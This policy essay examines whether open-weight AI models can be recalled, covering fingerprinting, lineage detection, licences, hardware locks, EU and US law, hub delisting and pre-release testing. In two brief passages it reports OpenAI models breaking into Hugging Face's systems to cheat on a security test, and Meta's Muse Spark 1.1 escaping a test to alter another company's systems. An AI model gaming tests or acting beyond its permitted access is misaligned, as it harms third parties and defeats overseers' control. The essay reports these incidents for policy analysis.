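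Gating makes a model less open because the developer can refuse people access. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user called hallowheart asked Meta to reverse a refusal. The user said they were affiliated with the Harbin Institute of Technology and planned to use the model for academic research on robots. The post doesn't include a reason for the refusal.

A developer that collected email addresses only to send recall notices might also lose an exemption under the EU's AI Act. The Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the exemption covers only models that the provider doesn't monetise, and that requiring user data in exchange for access counts as monetisation.

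### A different mark in each copy

A registration list can't show whose copy leaked if everyone has the same file. Giving each recipient a slightly different copy would solve this, much as serial numbers distinguish packages of a drug.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, do this with secret pairs of questions and answers, which they call fingerprints:

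1. The developer prepares many ordinary-looking questions and chooses a sensible but unusual answer to each.
2. It picks a random selection of these pairs for each recipient and trains that recipient's copy to give the chosen answers.
3. If a suspicious model turns up, the developer asks it all the questions. Each time the model gives the secret answer, every copy with that pair gets a point.
4. The copy with the most points is the likely source.

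Suppose there are 2,048 pairs and each copy contains a random 24.3% of them, the share the researchers used in one test. If all the fingerprints still work, the leaked copy should score about 2,048 × 0.243 ≈ 498. Any other copy contains only about 24.3% of those pairs, so it should score about 498 × 0.243 ≈ 121.

An unrelated model might also give some of the secret answers by chance. In the researchers' set-up, the probability of this is at most one third for each question. If the developer asks *M* questions and accuses someone only after more than *m* matches, the chance of a false accusation is at most:

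exp(−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/3)²)

With 100 questions and a threshold of 60 matches, this is less than one in a million.

Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into a model with 8 billion weights without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. Earlier methods could add only a few hundred at most before the model got noticeably worse or the fingerprints became easy to filter out. After the researchers inserted 8,192 fingerprints and trained the model further on ordinary data, more than 60% survived, or about 4,900, which is plenty for identifying a copy.

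Recipients might also cooperate to hide the source of a leak. In a test with 2,048 copies, the method almost always identified one member of a group of three cooperating recipients, provided there were enough fingerprints. The researchers leave combinations of threats, such as cooperation followed by further training, to future work.

This method requires the developer to query the suspect model, so it can't find a copy that someone uses privately. It also requires training a separate copy for each recipient. That might be practical for a few thousand business partners, but not for a public download page that gives everyone the same file.

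Finding out who leaked a model doesn't let its developer recall it. In January 2024 someone posted an unreleased Mistral AI model on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, and that the copy carried a watermark, or hidden mark. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* doesn't explain whether the watermark helped to identify the source. The file was still online when the article appeared, and Mensch seems to have responded on its page by suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution" rather than demanding its removal. A company more worried about its model would probably have reacted differently, but by then other people had already made new versions.

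Some researchers have tried to make an open-weight model leave a statistical watermark in all the text it writes, which could help show where people are using it. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes these watermarks as not yet suitable for deployment, because they make the writing worse and fade even after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Recognising a derivative

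A hash identifies only exact copies, so a hub that wants to remove a withdrawn model's derivatives needs another way to recognise them. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face don't document a parent model. Some of these may not have a parent, but the figure suggests that a search of declared relationships could miss many derivatives.

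Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples the numbers at fixed positions inside a model's files, usually 100 to 300 megabytes in total, and compares them with samples from the same positions in 37 well-known base models. Fine-tuning and compression usually change each number only slightly, so a modified model's samples still closely match those of its base model. For example, a compressed version of Mistral 7B had a similarity score of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

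The main test used 13 derivatives whose parents the publishers had documented. These derivatives included fine-tuned models, models with extensive further training and a descendant of a merged model. The tool identified all 13 parents and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. This is encouraging, but if the true rate of false matches were 2.8%, a test with 107 independent pairs would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. Bin Adil and Aamir also left two difficult models out of the score. The tool found no match for one, whose maker had added layers, and returned no result for the other because it couldn't read the compression format.

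The tool can sometimes estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Suppose a number is 0.20 in one parent, 0.40 in the other and 0.26 in the merged model. A mixture of 70% of the first parent and 30% of the second would explain this, because 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.26. The tool finds the mixture that best fits about half a million such numbers. For Monarch-7B, it estimated shares of 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, close to the published 36%, 34% and 30%. But someone has to give the tool a list of possible parents first, and it did not certify Monarch-7B as a merge despite the close estimates.

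These comparisons don't work for distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another model's answers. The new model may behave like the old one without sharing any of its weights. A survey, *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), describes weight-based methods as typically weak after distillation or merging unless their designers specifically planned for these changes.

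Other methods compare what the models do. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares their internal computations. It could still link a merged Japanese model to all three of its parents, although the match was slightly weaker than with most other methods. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) needs only the suspected model's outputs and the random order of the original model's training examples, which the developer must have recorded. Language models tend to remember the examples they saw last better than earlier ones, so if the suspected model's memory follows that same order, it probably descends from the original. The method puts a provable limit on false accusations.

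*Witness Overlap* (2026) reports that another test based on outputs, run on 176 language models, recognised 146 of 160 derivatives (91%) and falsely matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

Even such a low rate of false matches could cause trouble on a large hub. Suppose Hugging Face checks 2.9 million models for descendants of a withdrawn one, and 1,000 of them are descendants. With these error rates, it would find about 910 of the descendants but also flag about 1,210 unrelated models, which would be more than half of all the models flagged. The false-match rate is imprecise because it is based on a single false match, but a hub would clearly need a second check before deleting anything.

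False matches are harder to control when a model has several parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that aims to produce a short list containing all of a model's true relatives. In a test with two relatives among 50 candidates, the list was complete 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average.

*Stemma* (2026), which introduces another output-based method, warns that a false claim about a model's origin can have serious legal and reputational consequences. In July 2025, for example, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat it.

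Lineage detection would help identify models derived from a faulty one and stop hubs from supplying new copies. It doesn't show whether a derivative still has the original's fault, so someone would have to test for that separately. It would reduce openness only a little if hubs used it to send warnings, but more if they automatically deleted whatever it flagged.

### Signed files and inventories

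A developer can also digitally sign a model file, as software makers sign their updates, so that users can check where it came from. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this in 2025.

Signing alone wouldn't make derivatives traceable, because any change to the file invalidates the signature. Whoever makes a derivative would have to sign the new file and name its parent model. If everyone did this, a developer could follow the signed records from a withdrawn model to its descendants, but anyone who wanted to hide a model's origin could leave it unsigned.

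Since June 2026, developers' automated systems have been able to prove their identity when uploading models to Hugging Face without using a stored password-like token (Hugging Face, 2026). This should make it harder for an impostor to publish under a developer's name, but it doesn't add a signature to the model file itself.

Inventories would help organisations that use models. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for listing software components, can also describe AI models and their training data. A hospital with such lists could search them for a withdrawn model in minutes, as it could for the Log4j software library. Each model's entry would also need to name the models it was derived from, since many applications use derivatives.

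Researchers are working on more detailed records. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs that a developer trained a model in a particular way, for instance without certain harmful data. Producing these proofs for a large model currently takes far too much computing power.

Signatures and inventories barely reduce openness, because anyone can still download, run and change the model. They work only if people choose to create and check them.

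### What a licence can require

Some licences already mention updates and remote control. BigScience (2022), an international research project, wrote one for its language model BLOOM. Clause 7 requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model" and reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the licence, "remotely or otherwise".

Neither sentence gives the developer a general power of recall. Clause 2 grants an "irrevocable" copyright licence, subject to the other terms, so the developer can't simply cancel the rights of a user who follows them. A user who refuses a safety update might be breaking clause 7, but could dispute what "reasonable efforts" requires.

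The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* explains that BigScience wrote the update duty for critical failures of a model. RAIL stands for Responsible AI Licenses, which prohibit certain uses, and OpenRAIL licences are RAIL licences that also allow free access and reuse. The 2022 licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, included the same duty. Some users objected that it could force them to pay for every update, even if the new version was worse. A later licence, OpenRAIL++-M, no longer included the duty.

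The BigCode project, which made the code-writing model StarCoder, dropped the duty too. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* also explains that the model has no built-in way to restrict its use remotely, although a company that hosts it can cancel a user's access key. The later version of the licence in ScanCode LicenseDB, a collection of licence texts, still reserves the right to restrict use remotely but, as with Google's licence for Gemma, the developer cannot exercise this right on a downloaded copy.

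A licence can still affect what people do. A company's lawyers may insist on following it, and a hub may delete a copy that breaks it. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* describes the restrictions as a deterrent even when nobody enforces them, but says they may not be enough to prevent misuse. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* notes that, as of 2025, no precedent had established whether these licences are enforceable.

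*On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stronger version, "Modifiable" licences, under which a developer could require all users to switch to a new version, accept new limits on use, or stop using the model. To prevent abuse, the developer would have to act in good faith, treat similar users alike and allow reasonable time for the change. Anyone who had passed the model on would also have to pass on the developer's notice.

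In one of their examples, a developer publishes a model that analyses how people move, to help prevent accidents at work. The developer then learns that others are using it for mass surveillance. The developer could ban that use for everyone and give users 30 days to comply. If the model turned out to be open to too many abuses, the developer could end its use altogether.

Many open-source programmers would object that such a licence isn't open source. Gagnon and colleagues themselves quote the Free Software Foundation, which holds that software freedoms must be "permanent and irrevocable as long as you do nothing wrong". The reason is practical as well as moral, since a company can safely spend years building on a free component only if the author can't later change the terms.

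Gagnon and colleagues reply that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, doesn't list irrevocability among its criteria. They are right, but the definition forbids restrictions on fields of use, so a licence that let the developer add such restrictions probably wouldn't qualify as open source anyway. The RAIL Initiative accepts that its own licences aren't open source because they restrict how models can be used.

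They also argue that companies increasingly design their applications to work with several models, and that some developers will publish a model only if they can withdraw it later. The second argument seems stronger, because programmers made most of the replacements in Kim's study of retired hosted models after the shutdown date, so switching models is evidently not that easy.

Changes to the licence wouldn't automatically reach people who hold copies either. Gagnon and colleagues acknowledge that code-sharing systems have no "kill switch" and that copies don't send information back to the original page. They suggest that users could sign up for a newsletter about licence changes. But everyone who has republished the model would have to pass the notice on, and some of them will have abandoned their projects.

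The proposal might help most with stopping further distribution. With a Modifiable licence, Microsoft could have ended the right to redistribute WizardLM-2 and asked hubs to remove their copies. Users asked to update would be legally required to do so, at least if courts enforced the licence. The proposal couldn't change the terms of models that developers have already published under ordinary open-source licences.

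### Files that need permission to run

A developer could avoid relying on users' cooperation by distributing a model that works only with its permission. One method is hardware locking, which ties the model to approved chips. In a typical design, it would work roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, so that the file is useless without a key.
2. The user's chip proves to the developer's server that it is an approved type and is running approved software.
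3. The server sends a key that only the protected part of that chip can use.
4. The chip decrypts the weights internally and runs the model without revealing them to the user.
5. If the key expires after, say, 30 days, the chip has to request a new one.

To recall the model, the developer would stop issuing keys. Every locked copy would stop working within 30 days, even if its owner never read the recall notice. Because owners would have to keep requesting new keys, as patients must refill prescriptions, the developer could also use the requests to count the copies still in use.

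Casper and colleagues discuss hardware locking as a possible stage before a full release. They are unsure whether it would be useful, and expect it to help only in niche applications at best. Hardware locking requires specialised, secure hardware, which smaller developers may not be able to afford.

Another proposed way to keep control of a model that runs partly on the user's machine is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The developer would publish an encrypted model, and only the developer could prepare inputs for it. Current systems can handle models with only tens of millions of parameters, whereas Mixtral 8x22B has 141 billion.

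The other method, split deployment, keeps part of the model on the developer's server. The user's machine and the server must exchange data for every piece of text the model produces, which slows the model down. Researchers don't know how large the hidden part would have to be to stop outsiders from reconstructing it.

Casper and colleagues point out that none of these is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model independently. Someone with ordinary open weights can use them offline, keep the same version for years, study them and make a derivative. With a locked file, the developer decides whether users can do any of this. If the company goes bankrupt or shuts down its key server by mistake, a hospital's copy stops working even if nothing is wrong with the model.

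A locked model is therefore closer to a hosted model that runs on the customer's hardware. This can still be useful, for example for a hospital that doesn't want to send patients' records to another company, but people would lose much of what they want from open weights. And if a usable copy of the weights got out, the developer would have no more control over it than over a published model.

### Willing and unwilling users

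These measures do much more for people who would cooperate with a recall than against people who wouldn't:

| Measure | Recall conditions it helps with | Willing users | Unwilling users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated downloads | Holder records, contact | Get a direct notice | Little effect once copies circulate |
| A fingerprint in each copy | Holder records | Little effect | May deter known recipients from leaking |
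| Lineage detection | Identification, new supply | Can learn that their model is affected | Makes sharing on hubs harder |
| Signatures and inventories | Identification | Can find the model in their systems | No effect |
| Licence duties | Compliance, new supply | Have a clear reason to act | Matter only if someone finds and sues them |
| Locked weights | Contact, compliance, count | Can't overlook the recall | Bound for as long as the lock holds |

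The gains for willing users could be large. In the earlier example of clinics with a faulty model, the developer fixed 38%. If registration and inventories raised the share of clinics reached from 50% to 90%, and the other rates stayed the same, the developer would fix 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 68%. If a licence duty also raised the share that acted from 80% to 90%, the total fixed would be about 77%. These improvements are guesses, but none of them requires new technology.

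A lock is the only measure in the table that could force an unwilling user to stop using a model, but a developer can't add one to ordinary weights that people have already downloaded. Fingerprints can discourage a leak while only a few known partners have the model, but they don't stop anyone from using a leaked copy.

Developers don't seem to use these measures much. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 16 prominent open-weight models and model families, most of them language models popular in 2025. None of the documentation mentioned methods for tracing the model or a staged release as a safety measure, though some developers may have used them without reporting it.

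## What can developers and governments still do after release?

Most published models have no lock that restricts their use, no list of who holds copies, and no marks that distinguish one copy from another. If one turns out to be dangerous, its developer can stop offering it, warn users and publish a corrected version. A government can pressure the companies that distribute or run it. Some AI laws and bills mention recalls and shutdowns, but these measures work best for products that somebody still controls.

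### Recall in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines "recall" more broadly than EU law does for ordinary consumer products. Under the Act, a recall is any measure that aims to get an AI system returned to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. As in EU product law, a withdrawal only stops new supply.

The Act's definition of a recall covers only systems that a provider has made available to "deployers". That term excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist's copy seems to fall outside the definition. The definition also refers to AI systems, not models. A chatbot for patients is a system, while the weights inside it are a model that other companies can build into other systems.

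According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the EU AI Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. The provider must also inform the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers.

Suppose a company builds software for screening job applicants on an open-weight model, and the model turns out to be biased against older people. Such software is normally high-risk, and the company is its provider, so the company has to fix or recall it. This could work fairly well because a firm that sells recruitment software usually knows its customers. The model's developer has no duty under Article 20 unless it also provides a high-risk system. But the software company can act only once it learns about the fault, and the developer may discover it first.

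This duty isn't in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI amendment, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems with high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as toys. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

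Under the Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, according to the Commission's *Article 93* page. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these as the most extreme measures available. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. The power to make these requests has applied since August 2026, and a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

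Article 93 refers to recalling "the model", but the Act defines recall only for a system. The most natural solution is to use the system definition, which covers any measure that *aims* at return or disablement, because no developer could comply if recall meant getting every copy back. The Commission could then ask a developer to delete its download page, request that hubs remove copies, write to the users it knows about and publish a corrected version. A developer that did all this would arguably have carried out a recall even if thousands of copies stayed in use.

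Article 93 also applies only to providers. If someone else has uploaded a copy of the model, the Commission can ask the developer to seek its removal, but it can't use Article 93 to order the uploader or the hub to remove the copy.

Since 2 December 2026, the 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, including some systems that lack reasonable safeguards against generating such material. If users get around those safeguards, the provider should take corrective measures, but an explanatory recital says that these must be reasonable in light of how the provider released the system, "such as open-source releases". A website provider can be expected to follow up reports of misuse, but it will be reasonable to expect less of a developer whose files are on other people's computers.

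### Shutdown duties in the United States

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to shut them down. ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* gives the main threshold as more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million in training costs. An early version, reproduced in *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required that developers be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting training.

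Supporters of open models objected that a developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers. The final bill limited the shutdown requirement to training and to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. A company that had published its weights could have complied by switching off its own servers, while downloaded copies kept running.

The bill dealt with those copies through its rules on release. It would have barred developers from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. Before publishing the weights, developers would have had to consider what other people might do with them.

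Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could create a "false sense of security" because it covered only large, expensive models and not smaller, specialised ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Two later state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, focus on published safety plans and incident reports, and neither requires a developer to be able to withdraw a model. Incident reports could still help with the first step of a recall, finding out that something is wrong.

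Federal proposals in 2026 went further, though mostly by acting before release:

- In July, members of the House of Representatives proposed a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).
- In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, a decision that the company could challenge in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that they hadn't published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.
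- The Ban Superintelligence Act would require a permit to develop "advanced" AI at all, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

A White House executive order of 2 June 2026 explicitly ruled out mandatory licences or advance approval for models, according to K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). The administration then set up a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework is not supposed to restrict open models after their release.

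Yet ten days after that executive order, the government issued the export order that led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the effect as the global withdrawal of a technology. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions, partly because nobody can contain them once they are public. A model that its developer can switch off may therefore face stricter rules than an equally capable open-weight model.

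### What is left of a recall

A developer or government that can't recall a model can still use parts of the recall process:

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Delisting at hubs | People who would have downloaded the model later | People who already have it or find another source |
| Orders to cloud hosts | Customers of the companies that receive the order | People with their own hardware or a foreign host |
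| Notice to known business users | Licensees, large hosts and paying customers | Anonymous downloaders |
| Public advisories | Organisations that follow security news | People who don't know which model they are using |
| Fixes in products | Everyone who uses the updated product | People who run the model directly |
| Protecting likely targets | Possible victims, whichever model an attacker uses | Victims who don't adopt the protection |

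Only the last of these does much against someone who has the file, owns suitable hardware and wants to cause harm.

### The argument over delisting

Delisting, or removing a file from a hub, is the easiest of these measures. Its supporters can point to how concentrated model distribution is. *Beyond the Binary* calls Hugging Face the central repository for open models. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that repackage other people's models accounted for more than a fifth of recent downloads among popular models there. Hugging Face could therefore quickly delete an original model and many of its most popular copies from its site.

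As MacCarthy argues, withdrawing a model as unsafe would probably keep most companies and ordinary users away from it. A bank's lawyers, for example, would object to using a mirrored copy, and model hubs offer plenty of free alternatives.

MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, because people share published weights worldwide within minutes. MacCarthy rejects that conclusion, but an American order wouldn't bind foreign hosts such as ModelScope, a hub run by the Chinese company Alibaba.

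The download figures come from Hugging Face itself, so they show that many people use one site while it has the file they want, but not how many would look elsewhere if it didn't. Copies of WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 appeared after their developers deleted the originals, which suggests that others quickly start hosting popular models that are taken down.

Both sides may be right about different users. Delisting a model can prevent a good deal of harm from a fault that users want to avoid, such as giving wrong medical doses, but it does little to stop people who have a reason to look for the model elsewhere.

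A hub that removes a file within an hour may prevent most of the downloads the file would otherwise have had. If the hub waits two years, removal mostly affects people who have not yet downloaded the file and software that still fetches it automatically by name.

Deleting a model's page may also be worse than keeping it with a warning. When a developer deletes a model without explanation, users who depend on it look for a copy elsewhere, which probably won't have a safety notice. A hub could remove the file but keep the page, explain the fault and link to the corrected version. It could also let approved researchers download the old file to study the fault. *Responsibility follows control* similarly suggests that hubs are responsible for what they control, including the information they display about a model's origin and the access restrictions they enforce.

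### Orders to the companies that run models

Large models need expensive hardware, so many users rent it. By 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offered open models on their cloud services, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a US civil-liberties group.

A cloud company that runs an open model itself and sells access to it can switch the model off for all its customers at once. If it instead rents out machines on which customers install whatever models they like, it may not know which models are running. To find out, it would have to inspect customers' files, which many hospitals and law firms would find unacceptable.

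An order to take down a model is likely to work well when a cloud company offers the model in its own catalogue, but badly when customers run copies on machines they rent. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify certain customers and to be able to shut down the resources those customers used for training, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. But training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks, while a criminal may need only one machine to run a copy, which is much harder to notice among ordinary customers.

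Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the White House considered an order allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect have cut off US access to their models without a licence. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked both ideas in 2025. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the government still hadn't added open-weight developers to the list over their alleged copying of US models.

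Making hosts liable for the security of models from a particular country could achieve much of what a ban would, because few hosts would guarantee the security of a model that somebody else trained. The proposals would also affect safe models from that country, because they were based on where a model came from rather than on a particular fault, as a recall normally is.

### Businesses and government agencies

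A developer has no list of everyone who has its model, but it often knows its largest users. The licence for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) mentions this clause as a way for Moonshot to make money, but it should also give the company a contact at each large host that follows the licence. If the model had a serious fault, Moonshot might be able to warn companies that serve millions of people by sending a few dozen emails.

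Other business users become known because they disclose which model they use. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged that its latest product was based on a Moonshot model, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. Until a company discloses this, the model's developer and the product's users may not know that the company needs a warning.

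Governments can go further with their own agencies, which they can order to remove a model. Sharma reports that the US defence bill of December 2025 ordered the removal of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days. This order resembles a recall more closely than anything else a government has done with open weights, because it applies to copies already in use. Like the US directive on old routers, it works through agencies that have to obey. An agency that searches for the name "DeepSeek" could still miss a derivative with a different name.

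According to Sharma, every restriction on Chinese models that Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing, and a general ban on downloads might not be lawful. She also describes how expensive it can be to remove a product once people depend on it. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural US phone networks. The approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and six years later the work is still unfinished.

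Deleting a model file is free and, unlike removing phone network equipment, doesn't require anyone to climb a mast. But replacing the model can still be expensive for a company that has fine-tuned it or built other software around it. Unlike the phone companies, most users of a withdrawn model would be unknown to the government and would get no government money to replace it.

### Warnings and repairs

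A public advisory can reach users the developer does not know about. It should list the affected files and known derivatives, describe the fault and give the steps users should take. With only a warning that a model "may be unsafe", a small clinic cannot tell whether its software is affected.

People may also distrust advisories about AI models. In 2025 the US National Security Agency and another federal office considered an advisory about Chinese AI developers, but the administration dropped it, Axios reports. In September 2026 a bill in Congress combined promoting American open models with publicising the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). Readers could reasonably wonder whether such a warning is about safety or trade, even if the risks are real. Some owners of cars with Takata airbags mistook the recall letters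 for sales pitches, even without a geopolitical reason to be suspicious. A warning would be more convincing if it included test results that other people could reproduce.

Companies that build products on a model can often protect users without changing the weights. *Responsibility follows control* gives the example of a coding agent, a program that uses a model to write and run code. The model may produce a command that deletes a database, but the permissions set by the product's maker and its users determine whether the command runs. If a model starts producing destructive commands, the product's maker can limit what the agent can access, make deletions reversible, or require a person to approve those commands.

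Such a fix can spread quickly because many products have an update channel, even though the model file doesn't. If Anysphere found a fault in the model behind Cursor, it could replace the model or restrict what it does for its customers, even if they didn't know which model they had been using. This reduces accidents much more than deliberate misuse, because someone who runs the weights directly can also choose what the model is permitted to do.

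### Protecting likely targets

If nobody can take a dangerous ability away from its users, the remaining option is to make it less useful. A model that finds security holes does less damage if software makers have already fixed them. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer used to plan the order.

Defenders may get some advance warning. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. So when a closed model learns to find a new kind of security hole, defenders probably have about that long before an open model can do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI have given security firms early access to strong models so the firms can look for holes in widely used software. In July 2026 the developers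 of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days. Uren thinks people probably found them with AI.

Fixes for software vulnerabilities can take years to spread, as happened with Log4j. A few months may be enough for a large cloud company to install its fixes but not for a hospital with old equipment.

These defences work against any attacker, including one with a stolen model or no model at all. They don't depend on identifying copies or persuading anyone to delete them, so most of the reasons recalls fail don't apply. But each kind of attack needs a separate defence, and society may not know which defences it needs until a model makes an attack easier.

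### Checking models before release

All these measures leave some copies in use, so a developer has the most control just before it publishes the weights. This is the main argument for checking a model before release, either by testing it or by giving access in stages. *Beyond the Binary* explains that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models encourages developers of open weights to focus on safeguards before release, because they can hardly monitor misuse afterwards.

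MacCarthy uses a Meta model to illustrate the control a developer can lose by publishing weights. During a security test, a testing company's mistake let Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, where it altered another company's internal systems. Meta could restrict or replace that model at any time. In August 2026, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, which MacCarthy argues should be tested at least as rigorously as the hosted model. If the published version had the same fault, Meta could correct its own copy but not the copies other people had downloaded.

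A rough formula shows why the possibility of a recall should affect how much testing is worthwhile:

value of testing first = *p* × *q* × *H* × (1 − *r*) − *d* × *B*

Here *p* is the chance that the model has a serious fault, *q* is the chance that testing would find it in time, and *H* is the extra harm the fault would cause if nobody acted after release. The developer could still prevent a share *r* of this harm after release. Testing takes *d* months, and *B* is the benefit lost per month of delay.

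As an invented example, suppose *p* is 2%, *q* is 50%, *H* is 1,000 units of harm, and testing delays release by two months, at a loss of 3 units a month. For a hosted model whose operator could prevent 90% of the harm by switching it off, testing prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1 unit of harm on average but loses 6, so it isn't worth the delay. For an open-weight model whose developer could prevent only 10% of the harm, testing prevents 9 units and still loses 6, so it is worth the delay. The two cases differ only in how much harm the developer can prevent after release.

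Estimates of *p* and *H* are mostly guesses, especially for catastrophes that have never happened. But the formula helps show where people disagree, because supporters of openness mainly dispute *H* and *B*.

Supporters of open-weight models think the benefit of these models, *B*, is large. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told US lawmakers that industries across the economy benefit from open-weight models, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) adds that companies find it hard to keep their products stable when the provider of a hosted model keeps changing it.

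Open weights can also help with safety. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a security test. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, the models' safeguards interfered because the analysis involved real attack commands. According to Uren, the company instead ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own hardware, examined more than 17,000 recorded actions and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept its sensitive data in-house.

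This is good evidence that open models are valuable, but weaker evidence against testing them before release. Had Z.AI delayed GLM 5.2 by two months, Hugging Face might have had to use an older open model, which would perhaps have worked less well. Staged access reduces the loss further, because selected users get the benefits while testing continues. The loss is greater if a review has no deadline, or if only the largest companies can afford it.

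*Responsibility follows control* proposes a stricter standard for blocking a release, requiring a government to have clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The comparison with existing tools is a useful correction to *H*. If criminals can already download three equally capable models, a fourth adds little harm. But clear evidence may be hard to get before anyone has used the model, and after release it is too late to block it. A lower standard seems reasonable for requiring a test than for imposing a ban, since a test takes weeks, while a ban could prevent all of the model's benefits.

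The tests also have to examine what an open-weight model can do after someone removes its built-in safeguards, because users can remove them. The operator of a hosted model can rely partly on safeguards that it maintains itself. MacCarthy rightly replies that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too, but the operator of a closed model can notice an attack and block the account.

CDT argues that the US First Amendment, which protects free speech, may limit how far the government can regulate the publication of weights. A law that required testing of the few most capable models would probably be easier to defend than a general ban on publication.

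A check in one country doesn't bind developers in another. *Beyond the Binary* notes that one company can release, after minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish. If American developers hold back a model and a Chinese developer publishes a similar one five months later, the check only delays the risk by five months. The delay may still be useful if software makers spend it fixing the vulnerabilities the model could exploit. China may also become more cautious. Uren cites reports that Beijing is considering export controls on new open-weight models, and MacCarthy argues that the US would have more leverage in talks with China if it required safety checks for every model on its own market.
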